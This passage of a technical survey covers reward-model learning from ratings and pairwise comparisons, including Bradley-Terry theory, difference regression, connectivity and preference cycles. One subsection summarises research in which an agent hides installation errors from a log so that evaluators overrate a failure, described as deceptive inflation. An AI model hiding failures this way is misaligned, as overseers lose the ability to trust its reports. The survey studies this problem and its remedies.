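In the example, it is right 71% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second, an average of 53%. The gain over guessing is small, but it exists for every pair of increasing scales. Ordinary averages and medians don't guarantee any gain, however many reviewers take part.

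The result extends to longer lists, with each reviewer scoring a random pair. If every order is equally likely beforehand, the randomised method is more likely to recover the full ranking than any method that uses only the winner of each pair. But when the reviewers' scales agree, the randomised method is less accurate than picking the higher score, which is then always right.

The theorem assumes that a reviewer would give the same order in either format, so comparing can't be more accurate than rating. Wang and Shah say that this assumption suits peer review, where reviewers spend time on each item, but may not suit quick crowdsourced tasks, where ratings can contradict rankings and comparisons are often easier. Careful annotation of long answers falls somewhere between the two. Like the first calculation, but in a much more general setting, their result shows that unknown scales alone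 don't make comparisons better than ratings by the same person. The case for comparisons therefore has to rest on people judging more accurately when they compare.

### Using both

A developer can also collect both kinds of judgement. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score is the threshold between a good and a bad rating. Writing $\theta_a$ for the score of item $a$ and $\theta_0$ for that threshold, the probability of a rating $t$ is proportional to

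$$g(t)\,e^{t(\theta_a-\theta_0)}$$

where $g$ describes how ratings would be spread for an item exactly at the threshold. Comparisons between two real items follow the same formula, with the second item's score in place of $\theta_0$. Both kinds of data therefore inform one set of scores, and the threshold fixes the overall level that comparisons leave open.

In simulations with a fixed budget, Fageot and colleagues found that combining ratings and comparisons gave more accurate scores than either method alone when accuracy mattered most for the top items and the system chose which of them to compare. Ratings can sort a large pool with little effort but tend to bunch at the top of the scale, where comparisons help. The simulated judges followed known formulas, so whether the gain carries over to people depends on how noisy people's ratings and comparisons are.

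## Theory: errors that cancel between two answers to the same prompt

A developer who has a numerical score for every response must still choose a training loss. Ordinary regression fits each score separately, while difference regression fits the gaps between scores for the same prompt. Lee and colleagues hold the scores fixed and change only the loss, so their results isolate its effect and don't test whether people compare more accurately than they rate. In earlier experiments, pairing helped in some work on mathematical reasoning and speech quality, but Christiano and colleagues found that neither approach was consistently better on Atari games.

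### What the two losses measure

For a prompt with $k$ responses, let $e_j$ be the model's error on response $j$, the predicted score minus the given one, and let $\bar e$ be the average of these errors. Then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} e_j^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} (e_j-\bar e)^2 \;+\; \bar e^{\,2}$$

The left side is the loss in ordinary regression. Up to a constant factor, difference regression keeps only the first term on the right and drops the squared error in the prompt's average. If a model predicts 7 and 6 for two answers that score 9 and 8, both errors are −2, so the ordinary loss is 4 and the difference loss is zero.

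Lee and colleagues assume that the true reward has two parts:

$$r^*(x,y) = f^*(x,y) + c(x)$$

The model can learn $f^*$, but $c$ can be any prompt-specific shift, however irregular. The shift might reflect how easy a prompt is, or how generous annotators are on its topic. Here is a small example with two prompts and two kinds of answer:

| | Careful answer | Brief answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 9 | 8 |
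| Hard prompt | 4 | 3 |

The careful answer is one point better on both prompts. But the four scores have a variance of 6.5, of which 6.25 comes from the gap between the prompts and only 0.25 from the gap between the answers. Suppose the model can use only one feature, either the difficulty of the prompt or the kind of answer. Ordinary regression uses difficulty, which leaves an average squared error of 0.25 instead of 6.25. The model predicts 8.5 for both answers to the easy prompt and 3.5 for both answers to the hard one, so it can't rank the two answers to either prompt. Difference regression uses the kind of answer, because difficulty explains none of the differences.

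### Does capacity run short in practice?

Real reward models can use far more than one feature. Whether they waste useful capacity on each prompt's overall score level is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from a slightly different setting. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares eight loss functions for training a policy directly on recorded comparisons. Four, including DPO, use the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. The other four push the winner's score up and the loser's down separately, so they also penalise scores that are both too high or both too low for a given prompt.

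In a toy version, small networks had to order two responses to each of 2,000 prompts. Without a prompt-specific shift, all the losses were equally accurate. When the researchers raised both scores on half the prompts, the pairwise losses did better, but only for networks of intermediate size. The smallest network did about equally badly with every loss, and networks with more than four hidden units could remove the shift and still order the responses. The test favoured pairwise losses in one respect, because the networks received each response's shifted score as an input. A pairwise loss required only an output that rose with that score, whereas the other losses also needed a different cut-off for each prompt.

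Language models showed a similar pattern. Llama 3.1 8B won 19.0% to 21.5% of contests on ArenaHard, a benchmark with an AI judge, when trained with the pairwise losses, and 13.5% to 17.3% when trained with the others. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss also beat every non-pairwise loss. Results were mixed for a 3-billion-parameter model, and the two groups of losses did about equally well on an easy summarising task. The pattern also appeared on mathematics problems with checkable answers, which don't depend on an AI judge that might favour one kind of training. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 31.5% to 32.8% on these problems with the pairwise losses and 30.8% to 31.0% with the others.

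These experiments support the idea that correcting the level of each prompt can use up capacity. They don't isolate this effect in large models, because the eight loss functions also differ in other ways. The experiments also used data on wins and losses, whereas Lee and colleagues study numerical rewards.

### The bounds for a finite set of models

Lee and colleagues first consider a learner that chooses among $M$ candidate functions. The data contain $m$ prompts with $k$ responses each, so there are $mk$ rewards in total. The researchers measure each response's predicted and true reward relative to the average for its prompt and bound the mean squared error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of ordinary regression is at most

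$$2\varepsilon + \left(\frac{22F^2+4FR}{m}+\frac{18\sigma^2}{mk}\right)\log\frac{M}{\delta}$$

and that of difference regression is at most

$$\frac{8}{3}\left(\frac{7F^2}{m}+\frac{12\sigma^2+8FR}{mk}\right)\log\frac{2M}{\delta}$$

The most important difference is $\varepsilon$, the smallest average squared error that any candidate has on the full rewards, including their shifts. It doesn't shrink with more data. If no candidate can distinguish the easy prompt from the hard one, $\varepsilon$ is 6.25 in the example, even when a candidate has the gap between answers exactly right. The ordinary bound is then at least 12.5, which is useless because a model that gave every answer the same score would have an error of only 0.25 by this measure. Difference regression has no such term, so with enough data its bound falls below 0.25.

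The remaining terms reflect error from limited data. $F$ is the largest score that any candidate gives, $R$ is the largest possible observed reward, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The logarithm grows slowly with the number of candidates. Terms divided by $m$ shrink only with more prompts, because more responses to the same prompt provide little information about new prompts. Terms divided by $mk$ also shrink with more responses per prompt.

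The product $FR$ appears in both bounds but has a different divisor in each. In ordinary regression, a prompt's shift affects all $k$ of its rewards, so adding responses per prompt doesn't average it out. Difference regression removes the shift first, and the remaining variation averages out. The table shows the factor in front of the logarithm for 1,000 prompts, with $F=1$, $R=4$ and $\sigma=1$, and leaves out $2\varepsilon$.

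| Responses per prompt | Ordinary regression | Difference regression |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| 64 | 0.038 | 0.021 |

With two or four responses per prompt, the usual range for human data, these terms favour ordinary regression. Difference regression then has the better bound only if $\varepsilon$ is large enough to outweigh them. But both formulas are upper bounds with loose constants, so we can't use them to determine which method has the smaller error on a given dataset.

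A small prediction error also has to lead to good choices. Regret is the reward lost by choosing the response with the highest predicted score instead of the best one. Lee and colleagues show that regret is at most $2\sqrt{C-1}$ times the square root of the error bound, where $C$ is larger when the responses that a candidate might rank first are rarer in the data. A language model gives any particular long answer a tiny probability, so this guarantee is of little use there unless many answers can be treated as equivalent.

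### When ordinary regression reverses the order

The loss of capacity in the example left the model unable to choose. It can also choose wrongly if some kinds of answer are more common on hard prompts. Suppose that three quarters of the sampled answers to the hard prompt are careful, but only one quarter of those to the easy prompt are. A model that sees only the kind of answer then learns these averages:

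$$\text{careful: } \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 9+\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 4 = 5.25, \qquad \text{brief: } \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 8+\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 3 = 6.75$$

Comparing scores across prompts favours the brief answer by 1.5 points, although the careful answer is better by exactly one point on each prompt. This is ordinary confounding, as when a hospital that takes the sickest patients has the highest death rate.

Lee and colleagues prove a separation between the methods with an instance of this kind. It has two prompts, two responses, no noise, and a learner that chooses between the correct function and the one with the misleading averages. With 100 sampled prompts, ordinary regression chooses the misleading function more than 99.9% of the time, and more data makes this mistake more likely. Each time, the mistake loses an eighth of the reward range. Difference regression chooses correctly once it sees a single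 prompt for which both responses appear. With two responses sampled per prompt, the chance of seeing no such prompt among $m$ prompts is $(5/8)^m$, which is below one in ten thousand for 20 prompts.

The correct function still has the larger error after its overall level is corrected. In the version with scores of 9, 8, 4 and 3, adding the best possible constant leaves it with an average squared error of 6.25, compared with 4.69 for the misleading function. A model that recognised the hard prompt would avoid this problem. Reward models do read the prompt, so the main danger is that they only partly recognise which prompts are hard. For instance, if hedged answers mostly occur on questions where every answer scores badly, a model that can't fully recognise those questions may learn that hedging is bad.

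### When differencing does worse

Removing the shift also removes information that is sometimes useful. Lee and colleagues' simplest example has one prompt and a linear model with a single feature. The feature is 1 for a common response and 2 for a rare one. The model multiplies the feature by a weight $\theta$, so the rewards are $\theta$ and $2\theta$, and their difference is $\theta$.

Suppose the rare response makes up 1% of the data, and there are 1,000 noisy rewards arranged in 500 pairs. Ordinary regression can use all 1,000 rewards to estimate $\theta$, because even the common response has a reward of $\theta$. Difference regression can use only the pairs that contain one response of each kind, about ten on average, so its estimate has roughly 208 times the variance of the ordinary one. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the typical error is 0.45 for difference regression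 and 0.03 for ordinary regression.

If both rewards shift by $c$, difference regression is unaffected, but ordinary regression attributes most of the shift to $\theta$, which biases its estimate by about $0.98c$. Its estimate is still more accurate if the shift is smaller than about 0.46, because its lower variance outweighs the bias. The variance is lower because the model assumes that a response with a feature value of zero has a reward of exactly zero, so the reward of a single response helps estimate the gap between two. With a free constant in the model, this advantage would disappear in this example.

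Difference regression can also do better when there is no bias. If a feature marks a rare kind of prompt, ordinary regression has to estimate the feature's weight from few examples, while difference regression can ignore the feature because it has the same value for every response to that prompt. For linear models, therefore, neither method is always better, even when the model is correct.

### The simulated test

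To test the trade-off, Lee and colleagues simulated 200 prompts with eight responses each. The responses fell into two groups, and the learnable part of the reward depended only on the prompt and the group. Most responses to a prompt came from the same group. Lee and colleagues varied the chance that a response came from the other group and the size of the prompt-specific shift, on a scale where the learnable part has a typical size of 1. The table gives the regret of ordinary regression minus that of difference regression, so positive numbers mean differencing did better.

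| Chance of the other group | No shift | Shift 0.25 | Shift 0.5 | Shift 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | +0.003 | +0.016 | +0.198 |
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.005 |

When no prompt has responses from both groups, difference regression can't learn which group is better, and it does far worse whatever the shift. A 2% chance removes nearly all of that disadvantage. Only about 30 of the 200 prompts then have responses from both groups, but difference regression does at most 0.004 worse and up to 0.249 better. In this simulation, it is therefore the safer choice unless the important comparisons are missing altogether.

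A developer can also use held-out data to choose how to combine the two losses. Lee and colleagues chose the mixture that best predicted reward differences on held-out prompts. The mixture's regret was close to that of the better method whenever both groups appeared in the data. When they didn't both appear, this approach failed because the held-out differences also contained no information about the groups.

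### Tests on language-model responses

The larger experiment used 1,000 prompts from seven datasets. A small Llama model generated 1,000 responses to each prompt, and three existing reward models scored them. For each reward model, Lee and colleagues fitted linear scorers to the Llama model's internal representation of each response, using 800 prompts and between 2 and 512 labelled responses per prompt. They then tested the scorers on picking the best of the 1,000 responses to each of the other 200 prompts.

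With 64 or more labelled responses per prompt, difference regression had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. At 512, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower. Lee and colleagues don't report a consistent advantage between 2 and 32 responses, the range that includes typical human data. They conclude that the better loss depends on the number of labelled responses. The main result therefore applies to a developer with a cheap automatic scorer, and much less clearly to one who pays people to judge two or four answers per prompt.

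The automatic scores may also contain more prompt-specific shift than human ratings do, because training on comparisons leaves the overall level of a reward model's scores on each prompt arbitrary. This can't be the whole explanation, since the largest gain came with ArmoRM, which builds on scores learned from ratings. Lee and colleagues also ran a small mathematics test in which a reward model guided a search for solutions to 100 problems. With a linear scorer, the search solved 16 problems after training on preferences derived from the scores and 15 after training on the scores themselves. With a small network, it solved 13 and 10. Both differences are well within chance.

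Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide a closer test with human ratings. Their models trained without a target for each prompt's average rating are, in effect, difference regressions. On HelpSteer, which has four responses per prompt, these models ordered responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately than models trained with the target, at both model sizes. On HelpSteer2, which has two responses per prompt, the larger model's accuracy was 65.0% without the target and 68.1% with it.

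The theory's explanation is that HelpSteer's ratings contain a shift between prompts to remove, which accounts for about 26% of their variance, whereas HelpSteer2's contain almost none. But when the researchers gave each HelpSteer2 prompt the average rating of a different prompt, accuracy was 66.4%, still better than with no target, so almost half of the benefit didn't depend on correct information about the prompt. Having a target of any kind may simply have stabilised training. The HelpSteer2 models without a target also used settings tuned for ordinary regression, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

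### Errors that favour one answer

Differencing cancels an error only if it is the same for both responses. Let $u(x,y)$ be an error that depends on the response, such as extra credit for length or a confident tone. Leaving out random noise, the difference between two observed rewards is

$$h(x,y)-h(x,y') = \big[r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big] + \big[u(x,y)-u(x,y')\big]$$

Suppose a short answer deserves a 6 and a long one a 5, but annotators give the long one two extra points for its length. They rate the short answer 6 and the long one 7, so the long answer leads by 1 point when it should trail by 1. If annotators with the same bias compare the two answers directly, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that they will choose the long one 73% of the time.

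Pairing answers of similar length would make length bias cancel in the data. But such pairs provide no evidence about how much length should count, so how the reward model scored length would depend on whatever else it had learned. The policy could still drift towards longer answers.

A similar limit applies when the error comes from the model rather than the annotator. Lee and colleagues drop the assumption that everything the model can't represent is a prompt-specific shift. They prove that for any learning method and any amount of data, there is a problem on which the method's expected regret is at least proportional to $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$. In their proof, the part the model can't represent affects only one of two responses to a prompt, so taking differences doesn't remove it. The hard problem can have more prompts as the dataset grows, so the theorem doesn't rule out eventual success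 on a fixed problem.

Showing that flattery and length cause errors in real data takes separate evidence, but there is already a theory of one important source of such errors, which is that annotators can't see everything that matters.

### When annotators cannot see everything

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI agent whose evaluators see only part of what it does. In the main example, the agent has to install graphics software, and the evaluator reads a log of its work. If the installation fails, the log shows an error message, unless the agent ran the command in a way that hides errors.

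Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user will have trouble finding the problem, and not attempting the installation is worth 0. A log without an error could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely values such a log at −3. The hidden failure then looks two points better than the visible one, although it is one point worse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the evaluator prefers the hidden failure 88% of the time.

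In general, let $s$ be what the agent did, $o(s)$ what the evaluator saw, and $G(s)$ the true total reward. The evaluator has a belief $B$ about what happened, given what was visible. With enough comparisons, standard RLHF learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid o(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

up to a constant. This is how good the behaviour looks, and the policy learns to maximise it. If the evaluator saw everything, $G_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $G$ and the unknown constant would be harmless. In the example, the error $G_{\text{obs}}-G$ is 3 for the hidden failure and 0 for the visible one, so it doesn't cancel.

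Lang and colleagues prove that when this process leads to a policy that is not truly optimal, the policy must have at least one of two faults compared with an optimal policy that RLHF would reject. In deceptive inflation, evaluators overestimate the policy's behaviour more than they overestimate the optimal one's, which makes it look better. In overjustification, the policy gives up real reward to stop evaluators from underestimating it. For instance, an agent might fill the log with unwanted detail to prove that an installation succeeded. Trusting evaluators encourage deceptive inflation, while suspicious ones encourage overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same behaviour always looks the same to the evaluator. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same choices.

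One remedy is to model what evaluators believe. In four small simulated settings, standard RLHF never found the best action, while a version given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Even perfect knowledge of the beliefs may not be enough. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two behaviors, so no number of comparisons can show that one is worse.

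An evaluator who rates the clean log on its own has the same false belief, so this problem does not favour ratings over comparisons. The model also leaves out a possible advantage of comparisons, because it treats the evaluator's belief about each behaviour as depending only on what is visible of that behaviour. In reality, someone who sees an error message in one log may wonder why the other has none. Showing two responses together could therefore reduce an error that no pairwise loss can remove.

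## Theory: what the fitted score means when choices do not follow the model

Most of the theory so far assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. When they don't, fitting the model still gives every response a score, but the meaning of that score depends on how people's choices depart from the model and on which pairs they compared.

### When scores can reproduce the choices

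Write $\ell_{AB}$ for the log-odds that people prefer A to B. If every log-odds equals a difference between two scores, the scores cancel on the way round a cycle:

$$\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA}=(s_A-s_B)+(s_B-s_C)+(s_C-s_A)=0$$

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves the converse, that if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, some set of scores reproduces all the choice probabilities. These scores can be found by setting one response's score to zero and adding up the log-odds along any path from it to each of the others. The condition guarantees that every path to a given response gives the same total.

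Now suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. Each log-odds is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, so the sum is 4.16 and no scores fit exactly. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitting procedure still gives A, B and C the same score, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.50 for predicting the actual 80%. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that people were indifferent, although they had a clear preference in every pair.

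Choices can also violate the condition less severely. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. The table shows what different results for A against C would imply.

| A beats C | What can reproduce the choices |
|---|---|
| 90% | Bradley-Terry scores |
| 85% | Scores with another curve in place of the logistic one |
| 60% | No scores with any rising curve, though the order A, B, C still matches every majority |
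| 40% | No scores, and no order matches every majority |

If A beats C 85% of the time, the scores could be sound and only the curve wrong, because an arctangent curve predicts a result very close to that. A 60% result would not fit any curve that rises with the score gap. A's lead over C is the sum of two leads that each produce a 75% win rate, so any such curve must predict at least 75%.

At 40%, the majorities themselves form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward can match majority preferences if and only if there is no such cycle. It also proves that with three or more labellers who rank responses at random according to the Luce model, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Pairwise choices under the Luce model follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly,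 so these cycles come from the small size of the panel. For a fixed set of responses of unequal worth, adding labellers makes them disappear.

### What the fit recovers

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the data instead of the model. A dataset consists of triplets, each with a prompt $x$, a winning response and a losing response. For any two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the prompt, let $\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)$ be the share of the comparisons between them that $y$ wins. Pukdee and colleagues call this the conditional preference distribution. It is defined even if no hidden scores produced the choices.

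One way of producing data guarantees that Bradley-Terry scores will fit. Suppose a developer draws winners from a distribution $p_+$ and losers from a distribution $p_-$, independently of each other. The odds are then

$$\frac{\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)}{\omega(y'\succ y\mid x)}=\frac{p_+(y\mid x)\,p_-(y'\mid x)}{p_+(y'\mid x)\,p_-(y\mid x)}=e^{r(x,y)-r(x,y')},\qquad r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

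This happens when a strong model writes all the winners and a weak one writes all the losers. With such data, the formula gives a score of 2.3 to any response that the strong model produces ten times as often as the weak one, whether or not anyone likes it.

Pukdee and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any preferences that follow Bradley-Terry, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same conditional preference distribution. They suggest checking real data for this independence, and warn that the model may be wrong when, for instance, someone writes the winner by editing the loser. The check would raise many false alarms, because in ordinary annotation an excellent loser usually means that the winner was excellent too. The two are therefore dependent even if annotators follow the model perfectly.

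Their main theorem describes what fitting does when the model is wrong. The expected logistic loss equals

$$\text{constant}+\sum_{x,\{y,y'\}} w(x,\{y,y'\})\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big)$$

where $w$ is the share of all comparisons that fall on that pair. Fitting therefore finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, with more weight on pairs that annotators compared more often. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by disturbing artificial preferences in a way that left the closest model unchanged. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were near the same target with and without the disturbance, but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 6.6 percentage points with it and 2.8 without. More data can't remove an error that comes from the model.

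### Why the choice of pairs changes the score

If Bradley-Terry holds and the comparisons connect all the responses, the fitted scores approach the same values with enough data, whatever the weights. If Bradley-Terry doesn't hold, the weights can affect which response scores highest. In the 80% cycle, if 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and 10% are on each of the other two pairs, the best-fitting scores are about 0.54 for A, 0 for C and −0.54 for B. If 80% are instead between B and C, with 10% on each of the other pairs, B scores highest, even though people's preferences are the same.

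Comparing every pair equally often doesn't guarantee a sensible order either. In an example from Xing, people prefer response A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. Most people prefer A in both of its pairings, yet B's fitted score is about 0.12 higher than A's. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so when every pair is compared equally often, the response with the most wins gets the highest score. If each pair is compared 100 times, A wins 120 times and B wins 128 times, because B beats C so often.

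Xing explains such patterns by attention. In this model, the log-odds are the true difference in value multiplied by a number for how easily people notice it, plus any default tendency. A is the best response in the example, but its advantage over C is hard to see. A 60/40 split can therefore mean that two responses are nearly equal or that an important difference is hard to notice. We can't tell which from the choices alone, since a gap of 0.4 that people fully notice produces the same split as a gap of 4 that they notice a tenth as well. For a given small gap, reducing the multiplier to a tenth also means that people must make about 100 times as many judgements to find the better response.

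Developers can stop uneven sampling from affecting the score by giving every pair equal weight, as *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) does when it defines its Bradley-Terry scores. Equal weighting requires an estimate for every pair, and it wouldn't fix the problem in Xing's example, where the weights are already equal.

### Margin and connectivity

The choice of pairs also affects how much data the fit needs. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call connectivity:

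$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\text{average of }(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\text{ over the compared pairs}}{\text{average variance of }f-g\text{ over test responses to one prompt}}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two scoring functions the reward model could learn, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the scores $f$ gives two responses. Connectivity is low if two functions can nearly match on every compared pair and still differ on the responses that matter later. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, so it is closely related to the coverage term in Zhu and colleagues' bound.

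The other quantity is the margin, the true gap between two responses. For any threshold $k$, the share of test pairs in the right order is at least

$$\Pr(\text{margin}\ge k)\;-\;\frac{D\cdot C_n}{k^2\lambda}$$

where $D$ is a constant and $C_n$ typically shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. By this bound, halving the connectivity takes four times as much data to offset, and halving the gap that the model must resolve takes sixteen times as much.

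To see whether this applies to real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested all the models on prompts from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, and took the correct answers from another reward model.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
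| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had much higher connectivity than the two safety datasets and beat them despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test prompts. The four datasets differ in too many ways to separate the effect of connectivity from that of similarity between training and test data. In the artificial experiments, accuracy was reliably poor at low connectivity but not always good at high connectivity.

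### When each response appears once

The classical theory of paired comparisons estimates a separate score for each of $N$ items, which takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as $N\log N$. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, suits this theory. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* reports that it had 1.7 million votes on 130 models, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward-model training, each response often appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses have only $N/2$ comparisons and the classical guarantees don't apply.

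Data with one pair per prompt can't violate the cycle condition, because it contains no cycles. Any win probability for a single pair corresponds to some gap in scores. The Bradley-Terry assumption matters here only because one network scores all the responses, so what it learns from one pair affects how it scores the others.

The paper therefore treats reward modelling as a regression problem. The network reads an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers that represents a prompt and response, and predicts a score. If the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, choices follow Bradley-Terry and few choices are nearly certain, the predicted gaps approach the true ones. The rate is very slow for a long embedding. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks as

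$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}}$$

where $\beta$ is here the smoothness of the reward and $\alpha$ is larger when nearly certain choices are rarer. With $(1+\alpha)\beta=4$ and an embedding of 2,048 numbers, the exponent is about 0.002, and halving the bound would take $2^{513}$ times as much data. The theorem establishes that learning is possible in principle, but reward models must owe their success to some simpler structure in real preferences.

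### Is the right order enough?

A developer who generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score only needs the scores to put the responses in the right order. Any increasing function of the true reward would lead to the same choice. The paper therefore argues that reward models should aim for order consistency, and that matching the choice probabilities, as Bradley-Terry tries to do, is a harder problem than necessary.

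Picking the best response requires only the order of the rewards, but RLHF with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between them. In the earlier example with rewards of 2 and 1, the optimal policy gave the better response 73% of the time. Doubling both rewards preserves the order but raises that share to 88%.

The paper's formal guarantee is weaker than its argument. It guarantees that more than 50% of pairs are ordered correctly only if the reward model agrees with the annotators' labels more than 98.4% of the time. No model can agree that often when annotators make ordinary mistakes. A simpler argument is that if annotators choose the better response more than half the time in every pair, the order that best predicts their choices is the true one.

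Order consistency leads to an alternative to the pairwise loss, which is to train a classifier on single responses and use its predicted log-odds of winning as the score. With enough data, the classifier learns the chance of beating a random opponent:

$$P(y\text{ wins}\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big]$$

This rises with $r(x,y)$, so it ranks responses to the same prompt correctly as long as they all face the same pool of opponents. If good responses mostly face other good ones, they lose more often and the classifier scores them too low. A pairwise loss takes the opponent into account.

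The researchers compared the two methods in more than 12,000 simulated set-ups, in which reward models selected the best of 500 responses. Classifiers generally did better, and their lead grew as the labels became noisier, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The researchers simulated annotators' choices by applying a logistic formula to an existing reward model's scores, so the Bradley-Terry assumption was true by construction. The classifiers' advantage must therefore have come from how the two methods learn from limited, noisy data, not from avoiding a false assumption.

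### Comparing answers to different prompts

Once the reward is a function of an embedding, nothing in the mathematics requires the two responses to share a prompt. Pairs from different prompts also tend to have larger gaps, which makes them easier to label. Suppose the average quality of responses varies as much from prompt to prompt as individual responses vary within a prompt. Pairing across prompts then doubles the variance of the gap. In the paper's model, annotators who label 72.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly would label 77.8% of these pairs correctly. (The paper lists these accuracies beside variances twice as large as they should be.)

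In the simulations, cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models. The benefit was largest when the two responses to a prompt were the middle two of ten ranked responses, and it faded when they were the best and worst.

Human annotators may not provide the same benefit. The simulated annotator had a score for every response, so comparing a poem with an answer about South Africa was no harder for it than comparing two poems. A person would first have to decide what such a comparison means. The extra accuracy also comes from differences between prompts, which do not help in choosing among answers to one prompt. If the simulated annotator had learned from same-prompt comparisons, part of those differences would be arbitrary. If human annotators could judge cross-prompt pairs consistently, the pairs would help in a different way, by linking the prompts and fixing the constants that same-prompt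 comparisons leave open.

### Relaxing the logistic curve

When only the curve is wrong, a developer can learn it from the data. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, starts with the logistic curve and fits the scores, then holds the scores fixed and finds the curve that best matches the observed win rates without ever falling. The method alternates between these two steps. If score gaps of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 go with win rates of 60%, 80% and 70%, the method replaces the last two rates with their average, 75%, because the win rate should not fall as the gap grows.

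The training error never increases, but too many rounds overfit the data, so Yamasaki uses held-out results to decide when to stop. In simulations with an arctangent curve, and on football, baseball and tennis results, the method usually improved the ranking. It also predicted win rates better, with few matches by correcting extreme Bradley-Terry scores caused by overfitting, and with many matches by correcting the curve. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to language models by learning the curve together with the policy, whereas DPO fixes the curve as logistic.

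In simulations in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), the Bradley-Terry estimates were usually less biased than those of the more flexible method when the noise was standard logistic, and more biased when it wasn't. Some of that bias doesn't affect the order of the scores, because logistic noise of a different width only rescales them. Rescaling does matter in RLHF, where it acts like a change in the strength of the KL penalty.

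Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, cover a family of curves with one theorem, including Thurstone's and models that allow ties. The developer must still know which curve is right. Their main interest is how clear preferences help. They assume that the best response seldom wins by a narrow margin:

$$\Pr_x\big(P(\text{best response beats } y\mid x)-\tfrac12\le t\big)\le c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

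The parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value means near-ties between responses are rarer. If $E$ is the reward model's squared error, the reward lost by picking the response it scores highest is at most proportional to $E^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$. Leaving out constants, a squared error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.10 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.02 for $\alpha=0.9$.

Without the margin condition, Luo and colleagues obtain a bound of $E^{1/3}$, or 0.22. A tighter bound, proportional to $E^{1/2}$, also holds without the condition, because the reward lost by choosing the wrong response can't exceed the sum of the model's errors on the two responses. The margin condition therefore improves the bound only when $\alpha$ is above one half, and comparing it with $E^{1/3}$ overstates its value.

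### Do people's preferences run in circles?

Fitted scores can't reproduce a true cycle, whichever curve is used, so it matters how common cycles are. In the classic study, *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) reported that people choosing between specially constructed gambles could be led into consistent, predictable cycles. This remained controversial because, as Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) explain in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Tversky's statistical analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true order.

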